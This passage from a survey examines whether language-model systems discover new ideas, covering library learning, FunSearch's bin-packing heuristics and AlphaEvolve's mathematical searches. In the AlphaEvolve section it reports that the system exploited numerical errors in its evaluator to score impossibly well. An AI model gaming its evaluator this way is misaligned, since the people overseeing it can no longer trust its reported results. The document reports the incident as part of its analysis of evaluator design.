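In a collection of three drawings, babble's polygon function cut the total from 208 nodes (roughly, symbols) to 72, including the library. But Cao and colleagues noticed that the drawings contained pointless steps that scaled a shape by 1, which nobody would write by hand. They suspect that a program with its own function for scaled polygons generated the drawings. If so, babble recovered an idea that was already in the data.

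### Lemmas that the prover used once

Language models seemed to make library learning much easier, because they can write a general function on request. LEGO-Prover uses a language model to write proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. It stores lemmas, which are proved statements that later proofs can use as steps. Its prover tries to solve problems with the help of lemmas from the library, while its evolver proves lemmas the prover has requested and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. TroVE builds a similar library of Python functions for mathematics questions. Both papers report better results with a library than without one.

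Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often the systems reused what they had learned. LEGO-Prover had produced more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were given to the prover in the final, successful attempt at a problem, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. A search by lemma name, which allows for small edits, found six lemmas in two solutions each and none in three.

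TroVE did no better. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions, its final libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of these, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice).

TroVE writes 15 solutions to each question and chooses among them by majority vote, a technique called self-consistency. Five of the 15 use the library. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced these five with attempts that couldn't see the library, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, significantly in two. In number theory it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. TroVE's gains seem to have come from the voting rather than the library.

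For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. This version solved only one fewer problem than the original on a sample of 12. They think the system benefited mainly from self-correction, because the evolver keeps retrying lemmas that Isabelle has rejected. The sample is very small, but the result fits the counts.

They also suggest that the questions TroVE worked on may have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide, in which case no library learner would have found much to reuse.

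### The comparison at equal compute

A second study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method in which a language model turns a written proof directly into a formal one. LEGO-Prover's designers had given both methods the same number of attempts. But one LEGO-Prover attempt costs about 6 times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, partly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The table gives the percentage of competition problems each method solved.

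| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover is ahead in every row but the first. With the same compute, it is ahead in one row by less than a percentage point, level in another, and behind in four. The rows for 5% of the test set cover only about a dozen problems each, so only the overall pattern means much.

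Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also checked whether the model was adapting old lemmas instead of copying them. For each lemma, they measured what share of its words would have to change for it to appear inside a proof. Lemmas the prover had received were more similar to its proofs than lemmas it had not received, so it was using them. But this difference vanished when they counted only lemmas that resembled two separate proofs. LEGO-Prover was writing lemmas for one problem and using them on that problem, rather than reusing them on others.

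### Two systems that generalize and prune

More recent systems put much more work into deciding what goes in the library. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with an empty library and about 100 training theorems from a single field, such as inequalities. In the wake stage, a language model tries to prove the theorems, splitting hard ones into smaller theorems. In the sleep stage, the system groups similar small theorems and asks the model for general lemmas that would help prove each group. Once the library is full, the system drops the lemmas it uses least. The library stays below 100 lemmas, so the model can read all of it at once.

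They then tested each library on problems the system had not seen, and counted how often the proofs used it.

| Field | Lemmas in the library | Lemmas used in test proofs | Total uses | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

These lemmas carry over from training problems to new ones, which LEGO-Prover's rarely did. But only the inequality lemmas were used regularly. In number theory, 37 uses were spread over 29 lemmas, so at least 21 of those lemmas appeared only once.

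The inequality problems also show how much the selection matters. DreamProver solved 104 of 154 with its library and 55 without one. With a single pass through the two stages, it solved 76. When the grouping step was also removed, the library grew too large and the score fell to 53, slightly below the score with no library. This is the utility problem again, but caused by a crowded prompt instead of matching time. DreamProver used 48% fewer output tokens per problem than Hilbert, a rival system that treats each theorem separately, although the figure apparently leaves out the tokens used to build the library.

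*VERIBASE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to writing programs together with proofs that they work. One exercise is to sort a list of numbers by last digit. VeriBase extracts the step that inserts a number in the right place, then generalizes the step and its theorems from last digits to any property that has an order. It keeps a piece only if at least three exercises contain something similar, and it merges overlapping pieces.

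VeriBase built a library of 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems from 3,835 solved exercises, for about $431 in model fees. The average success rate of three language models on three other sets of exercises rose from 63.0% to 73.0% with this library. It reached 78.5% when the models also had a smaller library built from exercises of the same kind as the test.

The most informative experiment used 100 competitive-programming problems and one language model, with the same time limit per problem throughout.

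| What the model could look up | Entries | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 69 |
| The original solutions, unedited | 37,603 | 72 |
| A library without generalizing | 9,964 | 71 |
| A library without merging and pruning | 17,145 | 65 |
| The full library | 5,940 | 85 |

The model gained little from its old solutions until VeriBase had generalized and merged them. It solved four fewer problems with the unpruned library than with no library, though that difference could be chance.

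Zhang and Li's team also counted reuse in 661 successful solutions. Of these, 173 cite a library theorem by its full name and 117 cite library code. By this count, at most 207 solutions, just under a third, reuse the library, though the count misses shortened names and automatic uses. In one case, theorems from an exercise about how many people are in a waiting room at once helped with a problem about covering a stretch of time with intervals, because both need the largest value in a list. The model finished in 213 seconds with the library but ran out of time without it.

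### Agents' skills

Many language-model agents now save "skills", which are pieces of code or written instructions, to reuse in later tasks. Some reported reuse rates are high. In *SkillAny* (2026), web-browsing agents invoked learned skills in 31% to 56% of their steps, depending on the site. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took 79% to 86% of their subtask routines from a library instead of creating new ones.

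Such figures measure how often an agent selects a stored item, and an agent that must select something will have a high rate even if the items are useless. *LAGO* acknowledges this and notes that separating the effect of a skill's content from the general effect of having instructions in the prompt would take a matched experiment. The quality of public skills is another reason for doubt. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found at least one defect that hinders reuse in 91.8% of the 138,133 skills it examined. It adds that skills agents write for themselves currently bring little benefit on average.

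Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, ran controlled experiments in which agents wrote control programs for robots in 330 simulated tasks and saved code and notes for later tasks. Each agent worked for the same length of time with a library inherited from earlier tasks and without one. The researchers also split that time into three fresh attempts without a library and kept the best, to see how much of any improvement came from just trying more often.

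The library helped most when the agent was moderately successful without it. Agents that succeeded more than 80% of the time without the library gained 0.9 percentage points on average, those between 30% and 80% gained 12.0, and those below 30% gained 3.0. The strongest agents had little room to improve, and the weakest rarely reused what they saved. One agent wrote a routine that finds the long axis of a banana and pinches across it. On a later task with a banana and a Rubik's cube, its program used the routine and succeeded in all ten trials. Without the library, the agent's program failed all ten because the fingers landed on top of the banana.

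One result comes close to the matched experiment that *LAGO* calls for. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with a library another model wrote. The agent and procedure were the same, so the difference between the two libraries' results must come largely from their contents. Wang and colleagues also found that general routines for gripping and control carried over to a different simulator, but solutions to particular tasks did not. They warn that an agent can save a mistaken belief and carry it into every later task.

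### People save things for problems they haven't seen

People may choose abstractions differently from any of these systems. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few simple shapes and operations, such as adding two patterns or inverting one. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later use.

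Half of the participants worked through a series in which each pattern extended an earlier one. The others got groups of four patterns, which the researchers had made by combining a hidden component with a simple shape in four different ways. In these groups, the component was the best thing to save, although participants were never asked for it by itself. After the first pattern in a group, the component had occurred only once, and naming it then would have raised the symbol count used to measure compression from 12 to 13. Naming it that early therefore made sense only for someone who expected to need it again.

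The researchers compared people's helpers with those of several programs by how much each set would shorten the solutions to the whole series. A program that saved fragments common in past solutions, as DreamCoder does, did about as well as people on the first series but clearly worse on the second, where people came close to the best possible choice. Two programs based on GPT-5.2 did worse than people on both. A simpler program, which saved every finished pattern whole like the puzzle system described earlier, got stuck from the ninth pattern of the second series onward.

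The comparison slightly favors people, because the human helpers are the ones saved most often across 30 participants, which filters out individual mistakes. The team also didn't build a program that predicts future patterns, so the results suggest what existing programs lack but don't establish how people do it. Still, the experiment supports Cao and Yang's concern about evaluators that can't assess a concept's future value.

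### A new idea or a new name

A library entry is an abbreviation. Replacing each name with its definition gives a longer program in the original vocabulary, so a library changes how long programs are but not which programs can be written. Zito-Wolf made a similar objection to PRODIGY, whose rules had to follow from what the program already knew. He thought such learning was inherently unable to take in anything new, and found that it lacked "new representations with which to characterize the world".

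But this objection rules out too much. You can also replace "prime" with "having exactly two divisors" throughout a textbook, and primes are still an idea. Mathematicians value the definition because it lets them ask new questions and keeps their proofs short enough to find. It is more useful to ask how far an abstraction reaches beyond the examples it came from. A fragment without gaps is only an abbreviation. In contrast, babble's polygon function came from a hexagon and an octagon but can also draw a heptagon, and VeriBase's insertion step works for any ordering.

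The abstractions in these papers are nevertheless familiar. babble found scaled polygons, TroVE a test for primes and VeriBase the largest item in a list. Zhang and Sun's team describe DreamProver's lemmas as "typically well-known theorems". This is partly a result of the method, because a piece that recurs in many solutions is likely to be one that people noticed and named long ago, and a language model has probably read about it. Many of LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas may not appear in any book, but they were too specific to help with anything else. Reusable abstractions tend not to be new to the record, and an important new concept has to be both reusable and new.

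An experiment could separate these cases. Researchers would invent a domain with its own rules, so that its useful abstractions appear in nobody's training text, and let a system build a library on one family of problems. They would then freeze the library, and someone else would design a second, quite different family. The same model would attempt the new problems under four conditions, with the same total compute in each, counting the cost of building the library:

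- No library, with the extra compute spent on more attempts.
- The library.
- The solved programs from the first family, unedited.
- A library of the same size, made of random fragments from those programs.

If the library does no better than the unedited programs, the system is looking up old answers. If it does no better than random fragments, compression has not selected especially useful code. If it beats every baseline, researchers can remove one entry at a time and rerun the problems whose solutions used it. An entry matters if the system then fails on problems unlike the ones that produced it. If the system quickly writes the same entry again, the idea was easy to find. Giving the entry to a different model, as Wang and colleagues did with whole libraries, would show whether it also helps other models.

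VeriBase has passed part of this test, with 85 problems solved compared with 72 for unedited solutions. However, the problems were ordinary programming exercises, whose abstractions could have appeared in any model's training data. The pattern-building task is closer to an invented domain, and there GPT-5.2's helpers were less useful than people's. GPT-5.2 ran at its low-reasoning setting, so a stronger model might do better, which the same task could test.

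## What the bin packing heuristics evolved by language models contain

The library learners mostly named ideas that people already had. A search for one good rule, scored on one family of problems, might be more likely to find something new. The best-known claim that such a search has succeeded concerns online bin packing. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a program called FunSearch had found packing rules that beat First Fit and Best Fit on two families of lists. Other researchers have since analyzed the rules.

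### How FunSearch works

FunSearch is an example of code evolution, a loop in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator decides which to build on. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to bin packing and to two problems in pure mathematics. For bin packing, the loop goes like this:

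1. People write a fixed skeleton. It takes the items one at a time, calls a scoring function for every bin with room, including an empty one, and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. Only the scoring function can change.
2. FunSearch picks a few of the best scoring functions found so far and puts their code in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new version of the function. The model itself never changes during the search.
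4. The evaluator plugs the new function into the skeleton, packs the training lists and counts the bins.
5. FunSearch stores the function with its score and goes back to step 2.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of functions, called islands, so that one early success doesn't displace every other approach. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the same kind of loop to larger programs. One FunSearch experiment costs an estimated $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing and can involve millions of calls to the model.

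Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that the programs "tend to be interpretable", so that people can learn from them, and that the discoveries were "truly new".

### The rule c12

FunSearch evolved the rule c12 on 20 lists of 120 items. The item sizes were whole numbers drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin had a capacity of 150. The rule's score for a bin depends only on the slack, the room that would remain after placing the item.

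| Slack | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even an item of 100 leaves 50 units free. So c12 never chooses a bin where 8 to 21 units would remain, and the different scores in that range have no effect. It puts the item in a bin where at most 7 units would remain if there is one, and otherwise in the earliest bin where more than 21 would remain.

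This works because no item is smaller than 20. Suppose a bin has 75 units free and an item of 60 arrives. If Best Fit puts the item there, the 15 units left are too few for any later item. c12 leaves the item out of that bin. A gap of 20 or 21 is nearly as bad, since at most two of the 81 possible sizes would fit.

Here is what happens when the items are 75, 60, 70 and 90.

| Item | Best Fit | Loads afterwards | c12 | Loads afterwards |
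|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | bin 1 | 75 | bin 1 | 75 |
| 60 | bin 1 | 135 | bin 2 | 75, 60 |
| 70 | bin 2 | 135, 70 | bin 1 | 145, 60 |
| 90 | bin 3 | 135, 70, 90 | bin 2 | 145, 150 |

After two items, c12 has used one more bin than Best Fit. It later comes to use fewer bins only because later items fill the space it kept open.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found the same pattern in larger tests. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, c12 used about 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average. On lists of fewer than about 90 items, Best Fit did better on average, because the items needed to fill many of the bins that c12 had kept open never arrived.

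Herrmann and Pallez also wrote a plain version of c12, which uses Best Fit among the bins where the slack would be under 7 and First Fit among those where it would be over 21. It needed the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists and differed by fewer than two bins on the rest. The FunSearch team had already noticed that some of its rules used the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight. Herrmann and Pallez added the upper threshold and the reason for it.

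### Two rules that are hard to read

FunSearch evolved a second rule, c14, for bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that often resembles the job sizes in real scheduling problems. Here the sizes average about 40, and only about one item in twelve is smaller than 20. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, where c is the free space in the emptiest bin, c14 first computes

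(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

The heuristic then reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. A bin's score therefore depends on which bin comes before it, which has nothing to do with how well the item fits.

Herrmann and Pallez could not work out from the code what c14 would do, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared its choices with those of Worst Fit, which puts each item in the emptiest open bin with room. When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. When Worst Fit would have left less than about 20 units of space in the bin, c14 usually opened a new one. So c14 fills a bin exactly if it can, otherwise uses the emptiest open bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise opens a new bin. This description is approximate, and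 the number 20 does not appear in the code.

EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), a system from 2024, evolved another rule on the same five lists that produced c14. It combines exponentials, a square root and a bonus for bins with more than four times the room the item needs. For an item of 50, an empty bin with 100 units free scores about 3.5, leaving out a constant that every bin gets. An open bin that would have 1 unit left scores about 6.5, one that would have 2 left scores about 2.2, and open bins with more room also score below 3.5. So the rule puts the item in an open bin only if at most 1 unit would remain. This is the same pattern as in c12, but here a reader has to calculate the scores to see it.

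Herrmann and Pallez therefore reject the claim that these programs are interpretable, at least for c14 and the EoH rule. They call a method interpretable if people can correctly predict its results. By that definition, readable code isn't enough, and they had to study c14 experimentally, as they would a black box.

### A simpler rule that does as well or better

From these patterns, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a general rule with two thresholds, a and b:

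1. If the item would leave at most a units in some open bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit among the bins where at least b units would remain.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

On c12's kind of list, with a = 5, b = 24 and First Fit in the second step, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. On the Weibull lists, with a = 1, b = 21 and Worst Fit in the second step, it used 3.39% fewer bins than Best Fit, but only 0.12% fewer than c14 and 0.15% fewer than the EoH rule.

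Choosing the thresholds for a new distribution takes minutes on a laptop. With thresholds chosen for each distribution, the best version of the rule beat every evolved and standard rule on all the distributions tested. On one, a Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on the graph. This comparison favours the two-threshold rule, since nobody evolved new rules for the new distributions. With fixed thresholds, the two-threshold rule is as specialized as c12, and it too does poorly on short lists. But people can adapt it because they know what the thresholds are for.

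### Had anyone looked before?

Herrmann and Pallez also question what it means to call these rules new. Earlier theorists of online packing with random items mostly assumed that the packer does not know the distribution of item sizes. Those who assumed a known distribution nearly always studied sizes spread evenly from zero upwards, where there are always small items to fill the gaps. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on a known distribution with a minimum size above zero, or on Weibull sizes. FunSearch had therefore beaten general-purpose rules on a special case that, as far as they could tell, nobody had tried to solve.

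Herrmann and Pallez suggest that people had not thought the question important, or had solved it and found the answer too simple to publish, though they admit they may have missed something. Their claim about Weibull sizes may be a little too strong, because a 2023 paper on online packing with predictions also used Weibull items. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the new rules.

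Their criticism covers only bin packing. In its two mathematical problems, FunSearch searched for large sets with special properties, which are solutions rather than heuristics.

### Transfer to other packing problems

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested transfer on 6,064 lists from 12 collections, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. They compared five evolved rules with five standard ones: First Fit, Best Fit, Worst Fit, Almost Worst Fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first) and Next Fit (which keeps only one bin open at a time). The evolved rules were c12, c14, the EoH rule, FS2 (which FunSearch found on c12's training lists) and EoC (from a version of EoH that evolves only code). For each list, the researchers divided the total size of the items by the bin capacity to get a minimum number of bins, then measured how far each rule exceeded it.

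| Rule | Evolved on | Result across the 12 collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | (hand-made) | First overall; best or joint best on all but two |
| c12 | Sizes 20 to 100 | Second overall; never the outright best |
| EoC | Weibull sizes | Fourth overall; best on the one Weibull collection |
| FS2 | Sizes 20 to 100 | Best on one collection, near the bottom overall |
| EoH rule | Weibull sizes | Never best, never worst |
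| c14 | Weibull sizes | Worst on every collection |

On lists of 10,000 Weibull items, which were like the training lists, c14 used only 0.37% more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.00% for Best Fit. But across the 12 collections, c14 averaged 113.21% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit.

c12 seems to have held up well, but its code suggests a less flattering reason. In nine of the 12 collections, the bins hold at least 1,000 units, so a slack of 8 to 21 is rare. When it doesn't occur, c12 is simply First Fit with a preference for nearly exact fits. Its second place may therefore owe little to the idea that made it good on its own lists. When that idea does apply, it can do harm. If every item has size 20 and the bins hold 150, Best Fit puts seven items in each bin. c12 puts in six, because a seventh would leave 10.

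Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the evolved rules. They used a standard tool for every rule except EoC, which has only two constants, so they tried every combination within a small range. None beat the original. Across all the collections, retuning improved c14 and FS2 by less than 1% and made c12 and the EoH rule slightly worse. Poorly chosen constants therefore don't explain the failures.

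In a last test, they took each rule except Next Fit and created 100 lists on which it alone did best, all with item sizes between 20 and 100. They then tried each rule on the 800 lists made for the others. FS2 came within 1% of the best result on 28% of them, c12 on 20% and Best Fit on 12%. c14 came within 10% on only 6%. FS2 and c12 therefore coped with new orderings of the sizes they had evolved on, but both did worse than Best Fit when the sizes changed.

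### Later systems

Developers responded mostly by improving the evolutionary loop. EoH writes a short description of each idea in plain language and evolves it together with the code. ReEvo, also from 2024, has the language model compare better and worse candidates, write down why one did better, and use these notes to produce the next ones.

These changes make little difference on bin packing. In *Latent Heuristic Search*, Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) gave FunSearch, EoH, ReEvo and a fourth system the same small language model and 100 calls each. On Weibull lists of 5,000 items, the four averaged between 2,080 and 2,091 bins, a difference of about half a percent. FunSearch originally used far more calls, so these results are weak evidence of what the systems could do with more.

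Bin packing may also be too easy to separate these systems. In *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored such systems on nine problems by how often their programs gave valid answers and how good those answers were. EoH scored 99.7% on bin packing and 49.6% on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. ReEvo scored 94.2% and 38.9%. The team also found that the language models often broke working parts of a program when revising it.

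*ATLAS* (Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the problem statement and the input and output format, and a language model writes the whole algorithm. It groups its algorithms by similarity so that it can keep refining several different designs and combine them. In tests on four problems in delivery routing, factory scheduling and facility placement, its algorithms came within 0.46% of the best human-designed solver. On the two routing problems, EoH and ReEvo were 21% to 35% behind, but Yazdani and colleagues had restricted them to a simple skeleton that builds a route one step at a time.

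ATLAS matched the human solvers on routing but did not beat them, and its algorithms combine known techniques. One algorithm for delivery routes groups nearby customers, then repeatedly removes part of the plan and rebuilds it, which is a standard method. ATLAS also started over for each problem size, so these results don't show whether one algorithm transfers to other sizes. *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) reports that solvers designed by language models perform significantly worse when the number of locations or how tightly they cluster changes.

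### Evolved heuristics against strong human solvers

The best evidence for evolved heuristics comes from problems that people have worked on for decades. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run programs, on five such problems. The agents either improved a human solver or wrote one from scratch, and the researchers ran the finished programs on instances the agents had not seen. The table gives the best agent's result in each case. Lower is better, and a negative gap means the agent beat the best result on record.

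| Problem | Measure | Human solver | Agent improving it | Agent from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering jobs in a factory | Gap to best known | 2.05% | 0.45% | −0.46% |
| Travelling salesman | Gap to best known | 0.0143% | 0.0144% | 0.40% |
| Cutting glass | Material wasted | 5.34% | 5.19% | 18.71% |
| Scheduling power-grid repairs | Risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 | 16,696 |
| Loading trucks | Gap to best contest result | 0.42% | −0.29% | Well behind |

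The glass result is impressive because the agent started from a solver based on the winning entry in a 2018 competition, and its version was better on 13 of the 15 test instances and tied on the other two. The factory result is less impressive because the human-written solver was fairly basic. The repair scores cover only the six instances that every program solved reliably.

In the travelling salesman row, how well the agents did depends on which settings of the human solver they are compared with. Its default settings gave a gap of 2.24%, and every agent improved greatly on that. But changing one setting, the number of candidate routes the solver keeps, reduced the gap to 0.0143%, which no agent beat.

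Agents have also improved solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), agents started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, used only that year's problems as feedback, and produced solvers that beat the winners of the 2025 competition. The result shows that code evolution can improve on strong human work and that the gains can carry over to new instances. It doesn't show whether the gains came from a new search idea, faster code or better settings.

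*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) provides the best test of transfer and also examines what its evolved heuristics contain. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and its heuristic estimates how far each situation is from that goal. Gestrin and Seipp evolved heuristics on ten kinds of planning problem and tested them on 720 tasks of eight other kinds. The best one solved 368 tasks, while the best of 19 hand-made heuristics solved 352. Gestrin and Seipp chose which evolved heuristics to highlight by their test results, which slightly exaggerates the lead.

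The winner is a variant of FF, a heuristic from 2001. FF solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo anything, and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate. The evolved version adds penalties for goals not yet reached and for actions that change the same thing. The search started from a heuristic with almost no information, and nobody had shown the models FF, so Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorized it. They believe that the other three heuristics they highlight are new. One of these gives exactly the same estimates as FF but computes them faster, and it solved 352 tasks, as many as the best hand-made heuristic. The other two don't use FF's method and solved 333 and 306.

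### What a new idea would have looked like

Herrmann and Pallez call an idea scientifically interesting if it explains why a method works, can be stated apart from the code, and can guide new methods elsewhere. c12 by itself meets none of these criteria. In Lenat's terms, it has a then-part but no if-part. Its code contains the numbers 7 and 21, but Herrmann and Pallez had to supply the conditions under which they make sense, which are that many items are still to come and that few of them are small.

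A better candidate would have been a rule that set its own thresholds. Like the improved version of the gap rule, it could avoid leaving gaps too small for the smallest item, but it would estimate that item's size from the items so far instead of having it specified in advance. It could also switch to Best Fit near the end of the list. Such a rule was hard to write in FunSearch's skeleton, which gave the scoring function the new item and the room left in each bin, but not the sizes of earlier items.

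The rule might also have used a named abstraction, such as "dead space" for room that no later item is likely to fill. Like slack, this concept would also apply to assigning jobs to processors. Anyone who has packed a car knows the idea, so it would probably be new only to the machine. An idea that was new to people as well would have to do more, such as beat the best published methods on a packing problem that specialists had already tried hard to solve.

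c12 did contribute something, though. Unlike First Fit and Best Fit, it opens a new bin on purpose when every open one would be left with a useless gap. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a rule better than Best Fit existed may have helped them find their own. On Gowers's measure of difficulty, that knowledge is a hint, and in this case the hint came from a machine.

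## Whether the search or its human setup produces the gains

The human-written skeleton limited which packing rules FunSearch could easily find. Before every run of code evolution, people decide what a candidate can look like, how the evaluator scores it, which program the search starts from and what advice goes into the prompt. If these choices produce most of the gains, people deserve most of the credit. Researchers have started to test this by changing the setup and the search separately.

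### What people gave AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved one short function. It also uses the strongest models available and needs thousands of model calls instead of millions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program (usually a naive one) and an evaluator that AlphaEvolve cannot edit.

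In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most of the problems ask for an object, such as an arrangement of points, that makes some number as large or as small as possible. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved on it in several and fell short on others. The team gives no overall percentages. On an earlier set of more than 50 problems, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

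Some of AlphaEvolve's matches to known answers are weak evidence that its search found them. On a classical inequality whose best function is a bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve within a step or two, and the team concluded that the language model had recognized the problem. On another solved problem, which the model did not seem to recognize, AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 by itself and about 1.533 with hints. The true answer is about 1.5675.

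The team had to think as carefully about the evaluator as about the problem. For a puzzle about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses. In the first problem they attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it kept finding wildly irregular ones that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration to get impossibly high scores. The team later restricted similar problems to functions made of flat steps of equal width, which the evaluator could score reliably.

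### Heuristics for different phases of a search

That first attempt also led the team to a better way of using AlphaEvolve. They had asked for a solution directly, so each slow call to the language model produced only one candidate. In what they call search mode, AlphaEvolve instead evolves programs that look for solutions. Each program gets the best solution so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it, so one call to the model can start a search through millions of candidates. The evaluator scores each program by the best solution it finds.

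Early in an AlphaEvolve run, programs that make large changes to a poor solution tend to score best. Later, programs that make small adjustments to a nearly optimal one usually do better. The final result often comes from a chain of these specialized heuristics. Nobody programmed this division of work into AlphaEvolve, but people designed its search mode, which rewards specialization by scoring each program on the current best solution.

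These heuristics are hard to interpret, and the team mostly studied the solutions they produced. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding things already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle was the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### How much a hint is worth

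One of the 67 problems is to find the smallest possible Nikodym set. In a finite version of geometry, on a square grid with q points on each side, a Nikodym set is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The team then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, without saying how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually it matched the full figure. When q is 10,000, q^1.5 is a million and q log q is about 92,000. The hint is very short by Gowers's measure, but it changed the result more than the unaided search had.

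Other hints contained a method. For a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to some limit, AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known score of 2.6571 (lower is better). Once the team showed it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set, it reached 2.6390. The team found that experts in a problem's field always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users. AlphaEvolve tends to make full use of the advice it gets without departing far from it.

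### Two crude searches against ShinkaEvolve

The experiments so far change the setup and keep the search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did the reverse. Since AlphaEvolve's code is not public, they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) present in *ShinkaEvolve* and that the company Sakana AI developed. ShinkaEvolve picks promising programs to build on, favours unusual ones, switches between language models and periodically writes itself advice based on earlier attempts. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with two much simpler methods:

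- Random sampling asks the language model the same question many times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for a batch of 20 programs, then shows the model three of them with their scores when asking for each program in the next batch. It picks the three at random from those that ran without errors, so it does not favour high scorers. After ten batches it starts again.

All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain prompts and $20 per problem. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. An arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

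| Problem | Sequential sampling | Random sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0365 | 0.0334 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1178 | 1.1237 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.519 | 1.535 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
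| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
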